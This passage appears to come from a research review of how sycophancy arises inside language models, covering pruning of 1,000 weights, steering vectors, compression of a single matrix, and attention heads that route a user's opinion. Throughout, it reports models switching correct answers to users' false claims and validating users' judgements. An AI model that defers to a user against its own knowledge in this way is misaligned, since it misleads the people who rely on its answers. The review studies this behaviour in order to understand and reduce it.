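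Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a confound in comparing models. A model that is very sure of its first answer will resist every contradicting claim, whoever makes it. They therefore also applied remedies for sycophancy to individual models, using system prompts and, for two small open models, steering. The prompts mentioned only the user, but the models also adopted the credible sources' answers less often. The drop in sycophancy and the drop in adopting those sources' answers correlated at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

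Tests that measure only accuracy can miss this drawback. When Genadi and colleagues challenged every answer from Gemma-3-4B, the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 21% of the questions and from a wrong answer to a correct one on 11%. A version that never changed its answers would have finished ten points more accurate, even though it would have corrected none of its mistakes.

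Liu and colleagues found a related problem with instructions against sycophancy. With reasoning on, such an instruction raised Qwen-Plus's share of correct answers by 7.2 points when the user was wrong, but it didn't raise accuracy in DeepSeek or Doubao. In some settings it changed correct answers to "uncertain", so telling a model to discount the user evidently isn't enough to make it give the correct answer, even when it can.

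### How to choose a thousand weights

Two behaviours can rise and fall together without a common cause. Shapira and colleagues therefore looked for the weights (individual numbers the model learned in training) that support sycophancy, and set them to zero. They then checked whether updating from other sources also changed. They did this separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

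1. They collected 512 examples of each model giving in. Both models had answered these questions correctly when asked neutrally. In half of the examples, the user then endorsed a wrong option, and in the other half the user doubted the right one. Some of these remarks came with the question and others after the model's first answer.
2. They gave each weight w a pruning score, which estimates how much less likely the sycophantic answers would become without it.
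3. They gave each weight a preservation score, using 512 other examples. Half of these were neutral factual questions, and half were ordinary instructions. This score estimates how much removing the weight would disturb those responses in either direction.
4. In each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores.
5. They ranked the remaining weights within each matrix by pruning score, pooled the rankings, and set the top 1,000 weights to zero.

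The pruning score comes from the loss ℓ, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a response:

pruning score = average of −w × (∂ℓ/∂w)

The derivative ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and setting the weight to zero changes it by −w. The score is the product of the two, which estimates how much removing the weight would change the loss. If a weight is 0.02 and the derivative is −5, the score is 0.1, so removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.1 and make the sycophantic answer about a tenth less likely. The preservation score averages the absolute value of the same quantity.

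Each score measures one weight alone, so two weights that matter only in combination could both score low, and two redundant weights could both score high. But the researchers used the scores only to choose which weights to remove, and measured every effect after removing them.

A thousand weights is about one in ten million of those available. As a control, zeroing 1,000 other weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect on sycophancy. Most importantly, no example used to choose the weights included a claim from an outside source or a correct suggestion from the user.

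### What pruning changed

The table compares pruning with two alternatives: a steering vector, and a system prompt that instructs the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing. For each model, the first two rows show how often it gave in to the user, and the other rows show its accuracy on knowledge tests.

| Model | Measure | Original | Pruned | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
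| Llama | Gives in, familiar wording | 57.4% | 37.5% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama | Gives in, user claims to have a reason | 89.7% | 55.4% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Llama | MMLU | 57.0% | 57.7% | 35.9% | 45.0% |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 62.4% | 61.6% | 37.2% | 21.6% |
| Qwen | Gives in, familiar wording | 51.3% | 29.4% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen | Gives in, user claims to have a reason | 72.1% | 45.5% | 70.1% | 66.4% |
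| Qwen | MMLU | 67.9% | 64.3% | 57.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 39.6% | 40.2% | 22.4% | 36.2% |

Pruning carried over well to new questions, new wordings and new kinds of pressure. The prompt worked better than pruning in Llama unless the user claimed to have a reason, but it made the model much less accurate. Pruning also did some damage, such as lowering Qwen's MMLU score by 3.6 points, but the damage was small compared with the reduction in sycophancy.

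Steering did badly by both standards. Shapira and colleagues say that their steering vectors generalised less reliably than pruning, but these figures show that steering barely worked even on familiar wording. Its best result was in Llama when the user simply wanted an answer to be true. There, the model gave in 40.5% of the time, down from 57.7%. Steering also raised the rate at which Llama reversed its moral judgements under pressure from 33% to 66%.

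This was a fairly weak form of steering. The researchers subtracted the average activation after a neutral question from the average after a question with a wrong suggestion, then added a multiple of the difference once, at the last token of the prompt. This vector contains everything that changes when a user offers an opinion. Its failure is weak evidence about a router or about the attention heads that Chen and colleagues switched off in the same Llama model.

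Pruning also didn't fix other kinds of sycophancy. After pruning, Llama's feedback on users' work was about as positive as before, and Qwen's was slightly more positive. Both models still validated users' personal judgements nearly all the time. The argument about excess trust therefore applies to factual claims, and flattery needs a separate explanation.

### The corrections that were lost

After choosing the weights, the researchers tested how the pruned models responded to reliable sources. They measured how much the log-odds of an answer shifted when someone asserted it. In Llama, a user's false claim raised the log-odds of the false answer by 5.59 before pruning and 3.63 after, which multiplies the odds by about 270 and 38, respectively.

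| Model | Claim | Shift before pruning | Shift after pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama | Reliable source corrects the model | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen | User asserts a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen | Reliable source corrects the model | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

By this measure, pruning reduced the effect of good corrections on Llama more than it reduced sycophancy. Qwen kept more of its ability to learn from a reliable source, so the severity of the trade-off varies by model. Pruning also reduced the influence of users who were right, by 50% in Llama and 30% in Qwen.

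After pruning, the models could still learn from examples in their prompts. In one test, arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the labels "positive" and "negative", and the models had to work out their meanings from a few examples. Llama's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90% to 88%, and Qwen's rose from 62% to 68%. Pruning seems to have weakened the models' response to claims about the answer without damaging their use of the prompt in general.

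Shapira and colleagues then chose a new set of 1,000 weights using prompts that contained claims from reliable sources and no user opinions. This set shared 38.8% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, the new sycophancy set shared about 85% of its weights with the original in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so the overlap would have been below 100% even if the two behaviours relied on the same weights. Weights chosen for recalling facts shared only about 1% with the sycophancy set.

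An overlap of a third is far too large to be chance, but in both sets of examples the prompt names an option and the model replies with a letter, so some of the shared weights might just help the model copy a letter that someone has mentioned. The control for factual recall doesn't rule this out because its questions had no options. Copying can't explain what happens when a speaker only doubts an answer, since yielding to the doubt means abandoning the named option. In Qwen, pruning reduced the effect of such doubts by 34% to 41%, so something beyond copying must be involved. In Llama, the reduction was only 11% to 17%, which leaves copying as a possible explanation for much of the effect there.

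Most of the weights also aren't shared. One follow-up experiment could remove only the sycophancy weights that aren't also used for useful updating. Another could add corrections from reliable sources to the examples that pruning has to preserve. The researchers deliberately left those corrections out, because including them would have spoiled the test of whether the two behaviours share weights. The experiment therefore shows that removing sycophancy without protecting useful updating removes both, but not that the two are inseparable.

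### Evidence that the model still has the right answer

Several studies emphasise instead that a sycophantic model retains its knowledge. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for an internal signal that a statement is false. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between true and false statements, and separately between users with right and wrong opinions. Across 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the heads with the largest differences in one comparison were also among those with the largest differences in the other.

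Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging isolated statements, which went from 69% to 70%. These heads apparently help the model resist false claims. Training against sycophancy lowered agreement by 46% in one model and 93% in another, but hardly changed how well probes for the signal transferred between the two tasks, so it seems to have changed how the models used the signal more than the signal itself.

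Pandey concludes that models detect the error and agree anyway. The evidence that they detect it is stronger than the evidence that they agree despite detecting it. Gemma originally resisted 72% of the wrong opinions, so an average over all of them would mostly describe cases in which it did not agree. Finding the signal at full strength in only the conversations where the model agreed would be more convincing. The unchanged accuracy is also less reassuring in some models. Qwen3-8B scored 50% both before and after the same intervention, the score expected from guessing between true and false.

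### One direction in one matrix

In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël (2026) studied 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and claims to have traced sycophancy in ten of them to a single weight matrix. A model of this size has a hundred or more such matrices, so this would be a very small target.

The method relies on singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

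W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input extends in one direction, v, multiplies the result by a strength, σ, and writes it out in another direction, u. The parts are ordered by strength, so the first has the largest effect on a typical input. For example, suppose a matrix has two parts with strengths 10 and 2, and turns an input of (1, 1) into (10, 2). Halving the first strength changes the output to (5, 2). Noël calls this kind of change compression and applies it to the strongest part of one matrix in a feed-forward block.

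Compression lowered the sycophancy rate by 31 to 77 points in the ten models, and stronger compression had a larger effect. Strengthening the same part raised sycophancy by 18 points on inputs that were otherwise neutral. The edit failed only in Mistral-7B-v0.3, where deference was spread over many parts. Noël had predicted this from the matrix strengths before testing the model's behaviour.

The companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, finds the layer by computing a signal-to-noise ratio for each layer from the weights alone, so it needs no examples of sycophancy. A safe edit must be much smaller than one divided by this ratio. Large edits affected other abilities in complicated ways, but in the small model Gemma-4-E2B-it, a suitable edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

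Choosing the direction from the weights avoids a problem with steering vectors, which pick up any accidental difference between the two sets of examples. But nothing in the selection ties the direction to deference. The strongest part of a matrix may have many uses, and a forced-choice test can make general damage to the model look like reduced sycophancy. If there are two options and a model's rate of agreement falls from 81% to 50%, it may be guessing. Guessing can't explain a fall of 77 points, which would leave the model agreeing at most 23% of the time.

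The effect on neutral inputs is also hard to interpret. If no user has given an opinion, the model has nobody to defer to, and strengthening the direction may just have made wrong answers more likely. If the input did contain a view, the result is better evidence that the direction controls how much the model defers to that view.

Noël argues that a sycophantic model's behaviour follows the user's belief instead of the model's own representation of the world. Noël attributes this to instruction tuning, which trains the same weights to be truthful and to comply, two demands that conflict. This explanation is a version of the general push to agree. The behaviour as described would also fit a frame error, in which the model mistakes a question about the world for one about the user, but Noël's explanation doesn't require that mistake.

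### Whether the findings conflict

The two groups of findings agree on more than their titles suggest. A model can give a claim too much weight only if it has something else to weigh it against. The excess-trust and wrong-frame accounts therefore both predict that the model still knows the right answer. Evidence of this preserved knowledge rules out the idea that the model never knew the answer, but it can't show why the model gave the user's answer instead.

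Pruning 1,000 weights and compressing one matrix could disturb the same computation, even though pruning removes a few weights from many matrices and compression slightly changes every weight in one. Counting how many of the pruned weights lie in Noël's matrix would be easy. The two explanations differ on what else compression should change. If the matrix controls compliance with users specifically, a compressed model should still accept a correction from a textbook. If it controls trust in the prompt more generally, the model should become worse at accepting corrections, as the pruned models did.

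Excess trust could also work through a frame switch. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", with an instruction to either ignore it or rely on it, and then asked for the capital. After training on this task, models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families solved it 85% to 95% of the time.

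The researchers then compared runs that differed only in the instruction. In one layer of each model, they found a single direction that determined whether the answer came from the prompt or from memory. It also controlled the source of the answer in versions of the same models that had never been trained on the task, even without an instruction in the prompt. The direction can carry little information about the answer itself, such as "London", because it adds only one number to the residual stream.

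In the Sydney example, turning this switch towards memory would produce "Canberra". But the switch separates the prompt from memory, and a prompt can contain information from sources other than the user. If the model's memory wrongly gives Melbourne as the capital and the user pastes in an atlas, the same switch would make the model ignore the atlas. It would also make it harder to answer "What do I think the capital is?", because only the prompt contains the answer. Shapira and colleagues observed this trade-off, and here it would occur even if the switch separated the two perspectives perfectly.

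A reality router from the cup stories might do better. Those stories state the real colour in the text, so a model using the router must be able to read facts from the prompt. But the stories present the colour as plain fact ("In reality the cup is red"), while "The atlas says Canberra" attributes the answer to a source, much as "Anna thinks" does. A router that excludes every attributed view would exclude the atlas along with the user. Keeping useful corrections would require judging which attributed claims are more reliable.

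Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest how a model might come to treat a user's stated belief as a fact. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion reached the last token first, and the attention heads that normally retrieve the correct option then retrieved the user's option instead. To check that these heads retrieve answers, the researchers swapped the letters of two options without adding any opinion, and the same heads followed the correct answer to its new letter. The model apparently used its usual process for finding the answer, but the user's opinion directed that process to the wrong option.

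Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options, and many also carried the user's opinion when it described an answer without using any of the answer's words, so the heads do more than copy letters. The experiment would bear directly on excess trust if it included claims from professors and textbooks. If the same heads carried those claims too, switching them off would probably make the model miss good corrections.

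### The measurement that would decide it

Two changes to the existing experiments, ideally made in one open model, would distinguish the two accounts. The first is to give the user a track record. A prompt could say that the user answers 20%, 50% or 90% of such questions correctly, and give the same figures for an outside source. If the model treats the user's claim as evidence, the user's influence should rise with accuracy, as the source's does. The user's influence might still be higher than the source's at every level of accuracy, and the gap would directly measure the model's excess trust in the user. For example, a user who is right 50% of the time might move the model as much as a source that is right 80% of the time.

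If the user's influence on the model's answers stays the same however accurate the user is, excess trust is a poor explanation for sycophancy. Wang and colleagues' results with beginners and experts suggest this could happen, at least in small models. Constant influence would still be compatible with both answering from the wrong perspective and a tendency to agree with the user.

The second change is to apply a reality router while measuring how far each claim moves the answer. The measurement requires questions the model answers correctly, paired with a user's false claim, and questions it answers incorrectly, paired with a reliable source's true claim. Log-odds are a better measure than counts of changed answers because they show a shift even when the final answer stays the same.

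| What the reality router weakens | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The user's false claims, but not the source's corrections | The model was reading the user's belief by mistake |
| Both, by similar proportions | Trust in the prompt works through the frame switch |
| Neither | The error arises after the model has chosen the frame, from too much trust or a push to agree |

The router should first pass a test on the cup stories in the same model, since otherwise the last row could just mean that the router didn't work. A random subspace would show how much any disturbance of the same size weakens each kind of claim. It would also be useful to repeat the measurements with Noël's compressed matrix in place of the router.

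A further check could test whether an update was reasonable by the model's own standards. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's final stated belief with the belief implied by its initial confidence and its estimate of the evidence. This works even on questions with no agreed answer. Suppose a model rates a user as unreliable on geography, but becomes nearly certain that the answer is Sydney after the user mentions it. Something other than the model's estimate of the evidence must have changed its answer. If the model instead rates the user as highly reliable and updates accordingly, the mistake is in the rating.
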